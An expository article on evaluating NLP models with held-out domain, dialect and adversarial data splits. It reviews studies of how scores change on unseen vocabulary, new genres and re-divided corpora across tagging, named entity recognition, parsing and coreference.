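# Held-out domain and dialect splits: testing whether language models generalise beyond their training vocabulary

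## What a held-out test is meant to show

A held-out domain or dialect split divides labelled text so that the test part comes from a source, genre or variety of language that the training part lacks. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, use such splits to find out how much a model's score drops when the text changes. The usual alternative is a random split, which assigns examples to training and test by chance, so that both parts come from the same mixture of text. Models mostly score lower on held-out splits than on random ones, but the lower score is harder to interpret than it may seem.

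### Training, tuning and testing

In supervised training, people label a body of text by hand, following written annotation guidelines. A training algorithm then adjusts the model until its output on one part of that text, the training set, is close to the human labels. Developers use another part, the development set, to make choices that training does not settle, such as when to stop or which of several versions to keep. They leave the test set unused until the end, because picking the best of fifty versions on some data partly fits the choice to that data, and the winning score then overstates how well the model does on new text.

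Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation and list overfitting through repeated use of development and test sets as one of the field's recurring worries. They add that the split determines which form of generalisation a test measures, and that random splits can give optimistic estimates. They find no single right way to divide data, because the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the development set comes from the held-out domain, the developer has already tuned the model to text that was supposed to be unfamiliar.

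### Four tasks and their scores

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word its grammatical class. In "Janet will back the bill", *back* is a verb, though elsewhere it can be a noun, an adjective or an adverb. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that taggers label about 97% of English words correctly, roughly what people achieve. It also reports that a very crude method, which gives each word the tag it had most often in training, scores about 92% on newspaper text. A tagger can therefore get most words right by memorising its training vocabulary.

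Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and assigns each a type, such as person, place or organisation. In "Blair arrived in Washington", *Blair* is a person and *Washington* is a place, but in a sports report *Washington* may be a team. Most words are not names, so a system that marked nothing would still have high accuracy. Evaluators therefore use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true names it found. If a text contains 16 names and a system marks 10 spans, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 62%.

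Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on, its head, and names the relation between them. In "United canceled the morning flights to Houston", *canceled* is the head of both *United*, its subject, and *flights*, its object. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words for which a parser finds the right head; the labelled attachment score also requires the right relation. Parsers learn from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their analyses. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that Universal Dependencies, the largest open collection of treebanks, has almost 200 in more than 100 languages.

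Coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to the same thing. In "Victoria Chen saw her pay jump", a system should put *Victoria Chen* and *her* in one group. The usual score, CoNLL F1, combines three ways of comparing the system's groups with those marked by humans.

### Domain, genre and dialect

Most experimenters use "domain" to mean a body of text that shares a source, topic or setting, such as newswire or medical notes. A genre is a type of text with its own form and purpose, such as a syllabus or a poem, whatever its topic. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language that differs from other varieties in vocabulary, grammar, spelling or sound. A test is in-domain if its text comes from the training domain and out-of-domain otherwise. Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a broader term that also covers differences in date.

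Researchers disagree about what counts as a domain. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, found "no common ground". Some authors use the word for differences in vocabulary, others for differences in style, genre and medium together. The thesis *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020) uses it only for differences in topic. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that in work on pretraining data, a domain is often just a data source. Plank proposes a "variety space" with many dimensions, including dialect, genre, topic and the writer's age, in which a domain is a region without sharp edges. On that view, a dialect split and a genre split are the same experiment along different dimensions.

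People also disagree about which domain a text belongs to. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, hired 12 annotators to sort about 9,100 English sentences into 11 genres, with three annotators per sentence. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?", a line of fiction, as conversation. Academic prose, biography and textbooks remained hard to tell apart even in the longer passages. The experimenter therefore chooses what counts as a "new domain", and a ten-point drop between one pair of domains need not mean the same as a ten-point drop between another.

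### The lookup table and the context model

Suppose two systems are tested on recognising 1,000 place names in text. The first is a lookup table that stores every place name labelled in the training text and marks only those names, wherever they occur. The second ignores the name itself and uses the words around it, such as "the mayor of" or "flew to". It recognises 70% of names, whether or not they appear in the training text. If the test comes from a random split, 800 of the 1,000 names also appear in the training text, but if it comes from a new region, only 300 do.

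| Test | Names seen in training | Lookup table | Context model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 70% |
| New region | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 70% |

An evaluator who runs only the random split chooses the table, and users in the new region get a system that scores 40 points lower than the rejected one. The table's score equals the share of test names it contains, so it ranks below the other system once that share drops below 70%.

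Real systems combine memory with context. A system that gets 90% of seen names right and 50% of unseen ones scores 82% on the random split and 62% in the new region. Its accuracy on each group of names is the same in both places, so the 20-point fall comes entirely from the higher proportion of unseen names in the new region. The example overstates the accuracy of memory, since a name like *Washington* has several uses and a real table would make mistakes on names it had stored.

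### Changed inputs and changed labels

Write x for the input text and y for its label. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, describe a domain formally as a joint distribution over the two, that is, how often each pairing of text and label occurs. Any such distribution factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

A drop in performance between domains can come from a change in p(x) or in p(y|x). When p(x) changes, the texts are different or come in different proportions. This is covariate shift, and it is the only change in the place-name example. When p(y|x) changes, the same text receives a different label. This can be called labelling shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) calls it concept shift, and *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) calls it posterior drift.

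The classification depends on how much of the text the input x includes. *Washington* mostly refers to a team on a sports page and to a city or a government on a political page. The labelling rule has therefore changed between the pages for a system that receives only the single word, but it may not have changed for one that receives the whole sentence.

Now add some labelling shift to the example. Let the annotators in the new region follow a different guideline, under which a city name that stands for a government ("Washington passed a law") counts as an organisation. If 50 of the 300 names in the table are of that sort, the table scores 25% instead of 30%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that separates the two parts:

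E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the error, 0 stands for the old domain and 1 for the new one. Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected errors on a given text under the old and new labelling rules. The table's error rises from 0.20 to 0.75. Of that rise, 0.50 comes from covariate shift (0.70 − 0.20) and 0.05 from labelling shift. The arithmetic is easy only because the example specifies how the original annotators would have labelled the new region's text, whereas in practice somebody would have to ask them.

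### What the Ben-David bound allows

The standard theoretical result on the subject puts a ceiling on the error in the new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any two-way classifier h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

In words, the error in the new (target) domain T is at most the error in the old (source) domain S, plus the distance between the two input distributions, plus the average disagreement between the two labelling rules f_S and f_T. The distance d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one set of inputs. If the domains have the same input distribution and labelling rule, the error in T cannot exceed the error in S.

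The upper bound on error can be very high. In the place-name example, the set "names in the training text" has probability 0.8 in the random split and 0.3 in the new region, so d₁ is at least 1. Even with no labelling shift, the bound is then at least 1.2 for the table and 1.3 for the context model. No error rate can exceed 1, so the theorem rules out nothing here, and the context model's error did not in fact rise. Different inputs make a drop in accuracy possible, but whether it happens depends on what the model relies on.

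Ben-David and colleagues regard d₁ as too strict, so they replace it with a narrower distance that counts only the differences that matter to the class of classifiers in use. An evaluator can estimate this distance without labels by training a classifier to tell text from the two domains apart. The revised bound covers the labelling side of the problem with a separate term, λ, which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class can achieve on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both domains, and training on the old domain alone cannot be expected to produce a good one for the new. Measuring λ requires labels from both domains, so an evaluator with only unlabelled text cannot tell whether it is large.

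They expect the labelling difference to be small in practice, because parts of speech, names and similar categories are largely stable across domains. That seems right about language, but it is a riskier assumption about annotation guidelines, which differ between corpus projects. Chen and Xia add that when the new inputs never occur in the old domain, the old labelling rule has no determinate value for them, so the last term of the bound can take any value. A dialect with its own spellings is one example. Chen and Xia propose pairing new inputs with nearby old ones and comparing the labels in each pair.

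### Four explanations of a drop

An evaluator usually has nothing more than two scores, one lower than the other. The difference can come from any of four causes, or from several at once:

- Unseen vocabulary: the new text contains words or names that do not occur in the labelled training data, and the model depended on having met them. The lookup table fails in this way.
- Unfamiliar structure: the words are known, but the sentences are built differently. Plank cites a finding that imperatives are about a hundred times as common in a treebank of English web text as in newswire. A tagger that has rarely met an order such as "Book the flight" may take *Book* for a noun.
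- Text that is harder for everyone: short fragments or ambiguous names would also trouble a second human annotator, or a model that had trained on the new domain (the comparison behind what Calderon and colleagues call the target drop, as against the source drop from the model's own in-domain score).
- Labelling mismatch: the model answers as its own guidelines require, and the test labels follow others. The coreference corpus OntoNotes leaves out entities with a single mention, which are 60–70% of all entities, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, explain. A system that learned from it will miss most of what a corpus with fuller labels counts as correct.

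A drop in score caused by unseen vocabulary or unfamiliar structure is a failure to generalise, but harder text and labelling mismatch can lower the score of a model that generalises well. Labelling mismatch is a change in p(y|x), while harder text, unseen vocabulary and unfamiliar structure are all changes in p(x). An evaluator who has ruled out labelling shift therefore still has to determine whether a lower score comes from harder text or from a failure to generalise.

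The share of unseen words in a test set is not enough to explain a model's accuracy on it. Plank ran two taggers trained on *Wall Street Journal* text on ten test sets. Accuracy fell as the share of unseen words rose, with a correlation of −0.70. But three of the ten sets were in Danish, Portuguese and Swedish, and another was a sample of Twitter posts in which half the words were unseen. Without those four, the correlation was 0.23 and far from significant. Reviews by writers under 35 had the same share of unseen words as the newspaper test set, 20%, yet the stronger tagger scored 86.5% on the reviews and 97.9% on the newspaper. Sentence structure, harder text or different labelling might explain that gap, but we cannot tell which from a single accuracy figure for each test set.

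## Experiments that re-divide one corpus

Dividing an existing corpus differently is the cheapest way to get an unfamiliar test set, because nobody has to label new text. All the labels come from one annotation project, so a lower score is unlikely to be caused by differences in labelling between the training and test sets. It could still be caused by unseen vocabulary, unfamiliar structure or harder text. The hardest part of an old corpus may also be a poor guide to how a model performs on text from outside it.

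### Standard splits and random splits

Many corpora come with a standard split, a fixed division that lets researchers compare results directly. For the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled corpus, researchers train part-of-speech taggers on sections 0–18, tune them on 19–21 and test them on 22–24. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that the field had overfitted to this split, because researchers rarely publish a tagger that doesn't improve on earlier results. They retrained six taggers published between 2000 and 2018. On the standard split they reproduced the published ranking, with accuracies from 96.5% to 97.7%. They repeated the comparison on 20 random splits of the same proportions.

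Most of the ranking held up on the random splits, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, another of the six, did not. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger beat LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22%, a statistically significant lead. Its lead was significant in only one of the 20 random splits, and in two of them it did worse than LAPOS. On a re-annotated version of much of the same text, the Stanford tagger did worse in 14 of 20 splits. Gorman and Bedrick recommend that anyone claiming a new best system test it on many random splits. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later used repeated splits of several datasets to estimate the probability that one tagger beats another.

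Accuracy was also slightly higher on the random splits, and Gorman and Bedrick think this is because they shuffled single sentences. In the standard split, *asbestos* occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling spreads the sentences of such an article over both sets, so the tagger trains on parts of the articles it is tested on. For this reason, Brants (2000), in the paper on TnT, the oldest of the six taggers, had already argued for test sets of whole, consecutive articles.

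How much a model gains from such overlap depends on the model. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measures the effect of exact duplicates in purchase records. Models that learn from the words scored 0.8 to 8.6 points lower when identical items were kept on the same side of the split. On one dataset, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training item lost 8.6 points and a fine-tuned language model lost 3.4. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a published random-split score by subtracting a standard amount.

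### Seven tasks with new text as the yardstick

Gorman and Bedrick's evidence concerns the ranking of systems. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) concluded that random splits make the scores themselves too high. They split each corpus in several ways, scored a model on each split, and then scored it on a new sample from a similar source. They considered a split good if its score came close to the score on the new sample.

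They did this for seven tasks: tagging, two probing tasks, writing headlines, estimating how much correction a machine translation needs, predicting emojis in tweets, and sorting headlines by type of news. In the probing tasks, a simple classifier works from the sentence vectors of BERT, a pretrained language model. One probe classifies words, and the other detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The tagger was trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and its new sample came from the Xinhua news agency. The probes used text from books, and their new samples were other books from Project Gutenberg. For emojis and the two headline tasks, the new sample was later text.

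Søgaard and colleagues regard all these samples as in-domain, and they tested this for the tagging data. A simple classifier using only frequent words could tell the treebank's development and test sections apart with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could tell the development section from the Xinhua text with 69% accuracy.

Besides random splits they tried two harder kinds. In the length split, the longest tenth of the sentences goes into the test set, so every test sentence is longer than any training sentence. The adversarial split aims to make the two parts as different as possible in Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Finding the exact worst split is computationally intractable for a corpus of ordinary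 size, so the algorithm approximates it:

1. Arrange the examples in a ball tree, a data structure that makes it quick to find the nearest neighbours of any example by Wasserstein distance.
2. Pick one example at random as the centre of the test set.
3. Move its *k* nearest neighbours into the test set.
4. Train and tune the model on everything else.
5. Repeat from new random centres and average the scores over five runs.

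The test set is thus a group of similar examples that the training set lacks. The blog post *Your train-test split may be doing you a disservice* describes one such group from CoNLL 2003, a news corpus labelled for names, in which many examples contained sports scores, dates and sums of money. F1 fell only from 0.86 to 0.85 on that corpus, but from 0.46 to 0.31 on a corpus of unusual and newly coined names. Søgaard and colleagues call these splits worst-case, but an average over five randomly placed groups is milder than the worst case.

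Most of the reported scores are error reductions, r = (p_s − p_b)/(1 − p_b), where p_s is the system's score and p_b is the baseline's. If the baseline gets 50% right and the system gets 90%, the system has removed 80% of the errors. The baseline is random guessing, except for headline writing, where it is copying the input sentence.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New text |
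|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification (probe) | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Swapped words (probe) | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The score for the seventh task, translation quality, is the typical size of the error, so lower is better. It was 0.626 on random splits, 0.711 on adversarial splits and 0.767 on new text.

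Random splits overestimated the score on new text in all seven tasks, length splits in five and adversarial splits in four. Adversarial splits underestimated it in the other three, and on emojis the model did worse than guessing. An adversarial score is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on performance on new text. Adversarial splits still came closest on average, with a mean squared difference from the new-text score of 0.011, against 0.015 for length splits and 0.030 for random ones. The swapped-word probe accounts for more than half of each figure, but the order stays the same without it.

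Random splits also gave a misleading comparison between two versions of the tagger. The tagger's final component, a CRF layer, picks the tags of a sentence jointly instead of one by one. Removing it lowered the error reduction on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on new text from 0.927 to 0.930, a difference that Søgaard and colleagues call significant. A developer with only the random split would have kept the layer. This is a single case, and the gain on new text is small.

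Differences between the annotators of the two corpora could also explain the tagging result, as Søgaard and colleagues point out. They see no such problem in the other six tasks. In the swapped-word probe, which shows the widest gap, the label only records whether the experimenters swapped two words. Even there, the gap could arise because the text is harder. If older books use a freer word order, a swap may be harder to notice in them. A probe trained on the Gutenberg books would have helped to settle this.

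They did isolate the effect of date. They trained three headline-generation models on similar amounts of news, one on articles from 1994–1998, one on articles from 1999–2003 and one on a random half of the whole period, and tested all three on articles from 2004. The score, ROUGE-2, counts the word pairs that a generated headline shares with the real one. The model trained on older articles scored 0.161, the one trained on newer articles 0.208 and the one trained on the random half 0.205, while copying the input scored 0.110. Newspapers had been moving from *U.S.* to *US* over those years, and the model trained on the newer articles wrote *US* more often.

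Søgaard and colleagues conclude that their results refute the covariate shift assumption, by which they mean the idea that one can imitate new text by reweighting examples in the old corpus. The experiment does not refute covariate shift in the broader sense of any change in p(x), because new text may contain things that the corpus lacks, and no way of dividing the corpus can put them into the test set.

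### Nineteen languages

The main opposing evidence comes from *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024), which tested four models on cutting words into meaningful parts (*avocados* into *avocado* and *s*) in 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. Liu and Dorr set aside 10–50% of each language's word list, which contained no repeated words, as a "new" sample. They split the rest into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially, and compared the models' scores on the evaluation set with those on the new sample.

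When the new sample was also drawn at random, scores from random splits almost perfectly predicted scores on it. The best model had an F1 of 0.80 on both the evaluation set and the new sample. This match was nearly guaranteed, because both sets came from the same mixture. With adversarial splits, the model scored 0.76 on the evaluation set and 0.79 on the new sample, so the evaluation slightly understated its performance. Liu and Dorr would have preferred to use words from other domains for the new sample, but could not find such datasets for these languages.

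The results are more informative when they also chose the new sample adversarially. The best model's score then fell from 0.80 on the evaluation set to 0.65 on the new sample with random splits, and from 0.67 to 0.59 with adversarial splits. Across all models, the average gap was 0.15 for random splits and 0.09 for adversarial splits. This agrees with Søgaard and colleagues' claim that adversarial splits give a more accurate estimate when the new data differ from the old. But random splits were slightly better for ranking the models, with the order on the evaluation set matching the order on the new sample in 78.7% of cases, compared with 75.8% for adversarial splits.

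The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Random splits are a reasonable way to rank models, though the CRF layer is a reason for caution, but they are a poor way to predict scores on text that has changed. Adversarial splitting also has a drawback. In Liu and Dorr's results, the model trained on the random split did better on the difficult new words than the one trained on the adversarial split (0.65 against 0.59), presumably because the adversarial split had kept a whole region of the data out of training.

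### Splits built from a model's own representations

In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) split their data using the model's internal representations rather than length or word counts, which are an evaluator's guesses about what makes text difficult. They used two hate speech datasets. The first has about 22,000 posts from Reddit. The second, HateXplain, has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, labelled hateful, offensive or normal.

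They first fine-tune a language model on the task and record its vector for each post. They then use k-means to group the vectors into between 3 and 50 clusters, and assign each whole cluster to either the training set or the test set. The test set must hold 10% of the posts, and each label must have the same share in both sets. Subset-Sum-Split takes any combination of clusters that meets these constraints. Closest-Split starts from the cluster farthest from all the rest and adds its neighbours, so that the test set covers one connected region. Finally, they train a fresh model on the new training set.

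On Reddit, F1 for the hateful class fell from about 82% with random splits to mostly between 0 and 25% with Closest-Split. A master's thesis of the same title by Züfle (2023) gives exact figures for HateXplain, as F1 averaged over the three labels:

| Model | Random split | Closest-Split | Same Closest-Split model on independent posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.0 | 27.1 | 64.8 |
| BERT-medium | 60.2 | 21.6 | 60.8 |
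| RoBERTa | 64.1 | 29.5 | 65.4 |

The independent posts are a random tenth of the data that Züfle and colleagues set aside beforehand. The scores on them show that models can still learn the task from the reduced training set, so the failure is specific to the held-out region. The splits also transfer between models, as BERT-base scored between 27.7 and 36.6 on splits made with other models' vectors.

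No simple property of the text explains the drop. On HateXplain, the drop was smaller when the training and test sets shared more words (correlation −0.51), but on Reddit, word overlap had no significant effect. Züfle and colleagues take this as evidence that models have blind spots that people cannot easily see.

The splitting method itself may cause part of the fall in accuracy. Models tend to give the same prediction to posts whose vectors lie close together, but the label constraint puts hateful, offensive and normal posts in the same pocket in their usual proportions. A model that gives most of the pocket one label can therefore be right at most about 40% of the time, the share of the largest class. The accuracies in the thesis lie between 28% and 34%. A plot of RoBERTa's vectors is consistent with this explanation, since it shows the test pocket as a mixed region between the normal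 and the hateful posts. A control experiment on Reddit data is too. When Züfle built the splits from models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and so had never seen the labels, accuracy fell by at most seven points and usually did not fall at all. The pocket may therefore hold many posts that people also find ambiguous, or that annotators labelled inconsistently. Measuring human agreement on those posts would help test this.

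Züfle and colleagues expect their splits to underestimate performance in real use, just as random splits overestimate it. They recommend their splits only for research on robustness.

### Splits found by optimisation

A harder split is easier to interpret if it changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*, built such splits for spoken commands, where a system hears "Turn on the lights in the kitchen" and must return the action, the object and the place. The task requires both recognising speech and understanding language, but the standard test set of the Fluent Speech Commands dataset tests only speech recognition, because it has new speakers but no sentences that are absent from training.

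Arora and colleagues choose test sets by coordinate ascent, a procedure that improves a score by changing one part of a solution at a time. Each step decides whether a block of recordings belongs in the test set. For the Unseen splits, the score is higher when the test set resembles the training set. One test set has new speakers of similar age, gender and native language, and the other has new sentences with similar meanings and lengths. For the Challenge splits, the score is also higher when the test set is difficult, meaning that an existing speech recogniser confuses the speakers' words with other words, or that the sentences share few words and word pairs with the training set.

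The table compares two versions of one system, one trained only on this dataset and the other first trained to recognise speech on a larger dataset.

| Test set | No pretraining | Pretrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8% | 99.1% | 2.3 |
| Random | 94.6% | 97.2% | 2.6 |
| Unseen speakers | 92.0% | 94.2% | 2.2 |
| Unseen sentences | 78.1% | 88.2% | 10.1 |
| Challenge speakers | 87.2% | 92.3% | 5.1 |
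| Challenge sentences | 68.2% | 78.3% | 10.1 |

Pretraining seems to help little on the standard test but clearly helps once the sentences are new. Unseen vocabulary explains little of the drop on the Unseen sentences. Their overlap with the training data scores 98 out of 100 for single words and 87 for word pairs, so the combinations are less familiar than the words themselves. The random split was harder than the standard one, even though its speakers all occur in training, probably because the standard test speakers are all native speakers of English, while a random split also tests on other accents. The recogniser's word error rate was 10.8% for native speakers and 27.8% for the rest.

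The Unseen splits resemble real use, because voice assistants get new users and new phrasings every day. The objection that a worst-case split matches no real use applies more to the Challenge splits. Arora and colleagues warn that searching for difficult examples can also pick up noisy recordings and labelling errors, and they advise using the Challenge splits only together with the Unseen ones.

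### Choosing among many algorithms

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) collects 31 methods of splitting a dataset in one software library and tests a selection of them on the same data. On five text classification datasets, adversarial splits lowered accuracy by up to 36.1 points compared with random splits. For recognising names in CoNLL 2003, the largest drop in F1 was 14.1 points. The hardest method differed from dataset to dataset. One method, which divides the data where the links between similar examples are weakest, produced the 36.1-point drop on a set of questions but lowered F1 by 1.0 point on CoNLL 2003.

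On a dataset of sentences labelled for sentiment, splitting by the same method did not increase the model's error. A classifier could tell the two parts apart almost perfectly, but they differed mainly in length, with training sentences averaging 7.2 words and test sentences 15.3, and the model handled both equally well. The Ben-David bound allows for a large distance between two sets of inputs with no rise in error, so a high distance score does not guarantee that a split is hard.

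Tan and Grellois (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods*, search instead for the split whose parts are most alike. They treat a difference between the parts as a defect that makes estimates unstable. Such a split suits a model that will only be used on data like its training data, but it removes the difference that a held-out test is meant to probe.

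With so many splitting methods available, an evaluator can find a split that makes a given model look good or bad. A method's settings also affect the result. When Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters from 5 to 200 for one of the hardest splitting algorithms, the measured drop changed by a median of 15.9 points across 12 datasets of text, images and sound. They ask evaluators to publish the random-split score alongside the score from any other split, and to report the algorithm, its settings and the random seeds.

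## Scores on seen and unseen vocabulary

The most direct test for memorised vocabulary is to sort the test items by whether their words occurred in the labelled training data and score the two groups separately. This requires no new labels or splits. If a model does much better on the seen items, part of its score probably depends on which words the training data contained. Some of the gap may have other causes, because names absent from the training data tend to be rare, and rare names may be harder for reasons such as unusual spelling.

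### Measuring the overlap

The unseen-word rate is the share of words in the test text that do not occur in the training text. It depends heavily on whether one counts every occurrence or each distinct word once. If a test text consists of *the* 90 times and ten different unseen words once each, the rate is 10% by occurrences and 91% by distinct words. Entity coverage is the share of names in the test set that also appear as names in the training set. A stricter version also requires the same entity type, so *Washington* the team would not cover *Washington* the city. N-gram overlap is the share of sequences of *n* consecutive words in the test set that also occur in the training set. With long sequences, it detects copied sentences and stock phrases, which a count of single words misses.

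Let u be the share of test items that are unseen, a the accuracy on seen items and b the accuracy on unseen ones. The overall accuracy is then

S = (1 − u)·a + u·b

Suppose system A gets 95% of seen names and 35% of unseen names right, while system B gets 85% and 75%. If one name in five is unseen, both systems score 83% overall, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell them apart. If three names in five are unseen, A scores 59% and B scores 79%.

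The formula works for accuracy and recall but not for F1, because F1 includes precision, which also counts the spans a system marked by mistake. These spans are not among the test names, so the evaluator has to decide which group to count each one against, or leave it out.

### Unseen names

Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017) give the fullest breakdown for names in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*. They trained three systems on the training part of each of several English corpora and evaluated them on 19 test sets of newswire, broadcasts, telephone calls, weblogs and tweets. To make the corpora comparable, they kept only persons, locations and organisations. A name counted as unseen if its exact wording did not occur as a name in that corpus's training part. The table gives recall for Stanford NER, the most widely used of the three systems.

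| Test set | Unseen names | Recall, all names | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 newswire | 50% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| OntoNotes newswire | 45% | 81% | 94% | 66% |
| ACE newswire | 45% | 48% | 70% | 25% |
| ACE broadcast conversation | 42% | 51% | 71% | 25% |
| ACE weblogs | 85% | 22% | 78% | 13% |
| Ritter (Twitter) | 75% | 35% | 80% | 20% |

Across all 19 test sets, Stanford NER's F1 averaged 83.8 on seen names and 48.1 on unseen ones. CRFSuite, a simpler system, averaged 75.0 and 45.6. These scores leave out false alarms on words that are not names, so they are higher than ordinary F1. The third system, SENNA, uses word vectors learned from unlabelled text, and Augenstein and colleagues report a smaller gap for it. But on several corpora, the figures printed for SENNA on unseen names are identical to Stanford NER's on seen names, so SENNA's average is unreliable.

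ACE, a corpus with several genres, had training sets of similar size for broadcast conversation (1,157 names) and weblogs (954 names), but recall was 51% on broadcast conversation and 22% on weblogs. The share of unseen names was 42% for broadcast conversation and 85% for weblogs. By the formula above, this difference alone would lower recall from 51% to about 32%, which is roughly two thirds of the 29-point gap. Most of the rest arises because the weblog model found only half as large a share of its unseen names.

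The share of unseen names is 45% in both newswire corpora, OntoNotes and ACE, so it does not explain the 33-point difference in recall between them. Stanford NER did worse on both seen and unseen names in ACE. The OntoNotes model was trained on about thirteen times as many names, and ACE has special rules for some organisations.

The published figures for all 19 test sets give a strong correlation, about −0.75, between the share of unseen names and Stanford NER's F1. Training size explains part of this correlation, because a small training set leaves more names unseen and also teaches a system less about context. The UMBC Twitter corpus has the highest share of unseen names, 93%, and only 321 names to train on. When Augenstein and colleagues cut every training set to that size, the other two Twitter corpora scored about as well as newswire, or better.

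Augenstein and colleagues also built a real version of the lookup table, which gives each stored name its most frequent label and prefers the longest match. It did worse than the imaginary one, finding only 23% of the names in the CoNLL test set although half of them had occurred in training. They argue that this simple baseline consistently predicts how well the trained systems will do, but their figures support a weaker claim. The correlation with Stanford NER's F1 is about 0.58, and on OntoNotes broadcast news the table scored 24 while Stanford NER scored 86.

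The most surprising result comes from their test across corpora, in which they trained each system on OntoNotes newswire and tested it on the other 18 test sets:

| Stanford NER, average F1 | Seen names | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same corpus | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| Trained on OntoNotes newswire | 54.4 | 50.6 |

The score on seen names fell by 29 points and the score on unseen names rose slightly, so memorised names don't fully explain the drop. If they did, the model would have kept its high score on seen names and lost points only because fewer names were seen. In text from other sources, names seen in newswire were hardly easier for the model than new ones. Possible reasons include different labelling rules and different formatting. For example, the names in ACE broadcast news are all in lower case, and Stanford NER found none of them. Extra training data may also have masked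 a real loss on unseen names, because the OntoNotes model had far more data than most of the models it replaced.

### Word pairs in parsing and coreference

A model can memorise combinations of words as well as single words. Around 2000, the leading statistical parsers counted how often pairs of words, such as *canceled* and *flights*, occurred together as head and dependent. Researchers had trained and tuned these parsers almost entirely on the *Wall Street Journal*. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) reports that one of them, the Charniak parser, had an F1 of 89.7 on the *Journal* and 82.9 on the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose from many genres.

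The Charniak parser's seven-point drop is unlikely to come from losing head-and-dependent word pairs, although pairs from financial news may never occur in fiction. Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, removed all such pairs from a similar parser and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little, even on familiar text. Pairs learned from one corpus were also of little use on another. Gildea worked with an approximate copy of a different parser, so the conclusion about the Charniak parser is an inference from his results.

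In coreference resolution, memorised words seem to matter more. Moosavi and Strube (2017), in *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution*, counted how many of the coreferent expressions in the test set of OntoNotes, then the field's standard benchmark, had also been coreferent in the training or development data. Excluding pronouns, the share was 38% for telephone conversations, 39% for weblogs and 77% for the Bible. They then removed the Bible from the training and development sets, retrained several systems and tested them on the Bible, and did the same with weblogs. The scores are CoNLL F1.

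| System | Bible kept | Bible removed | Weblogs kept | Weblogs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep-coref | 75.6 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| cort | 72.6 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 58.9 |
| cort without word features | 69.5 | 64.3 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

This design avoids the problem of rare names, because the test text stays the same and only the training data changes. The two versions of cort show how much the word features contribute. On the Bible, these features added 3.1 points when the training data included other parts of the Bible and 0.3 points when it did not. On weblogs, where fewer expressions recur, they added 2.5 and 1.8 points respectively.

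Without word features, cort still lost 5.2 points on the Bible, so something else caused much of the drop. Moosavi and Strube suggest that a system can also memorise other properties of the expressions it has seen. Removing the Bible from the training data also removes examples of its sentence structure. The result for deep-coref, a neural system that relies mainly on word vectors, is harder to interpret because they trained it for 100 rounds with the genre included and only 50 without it.

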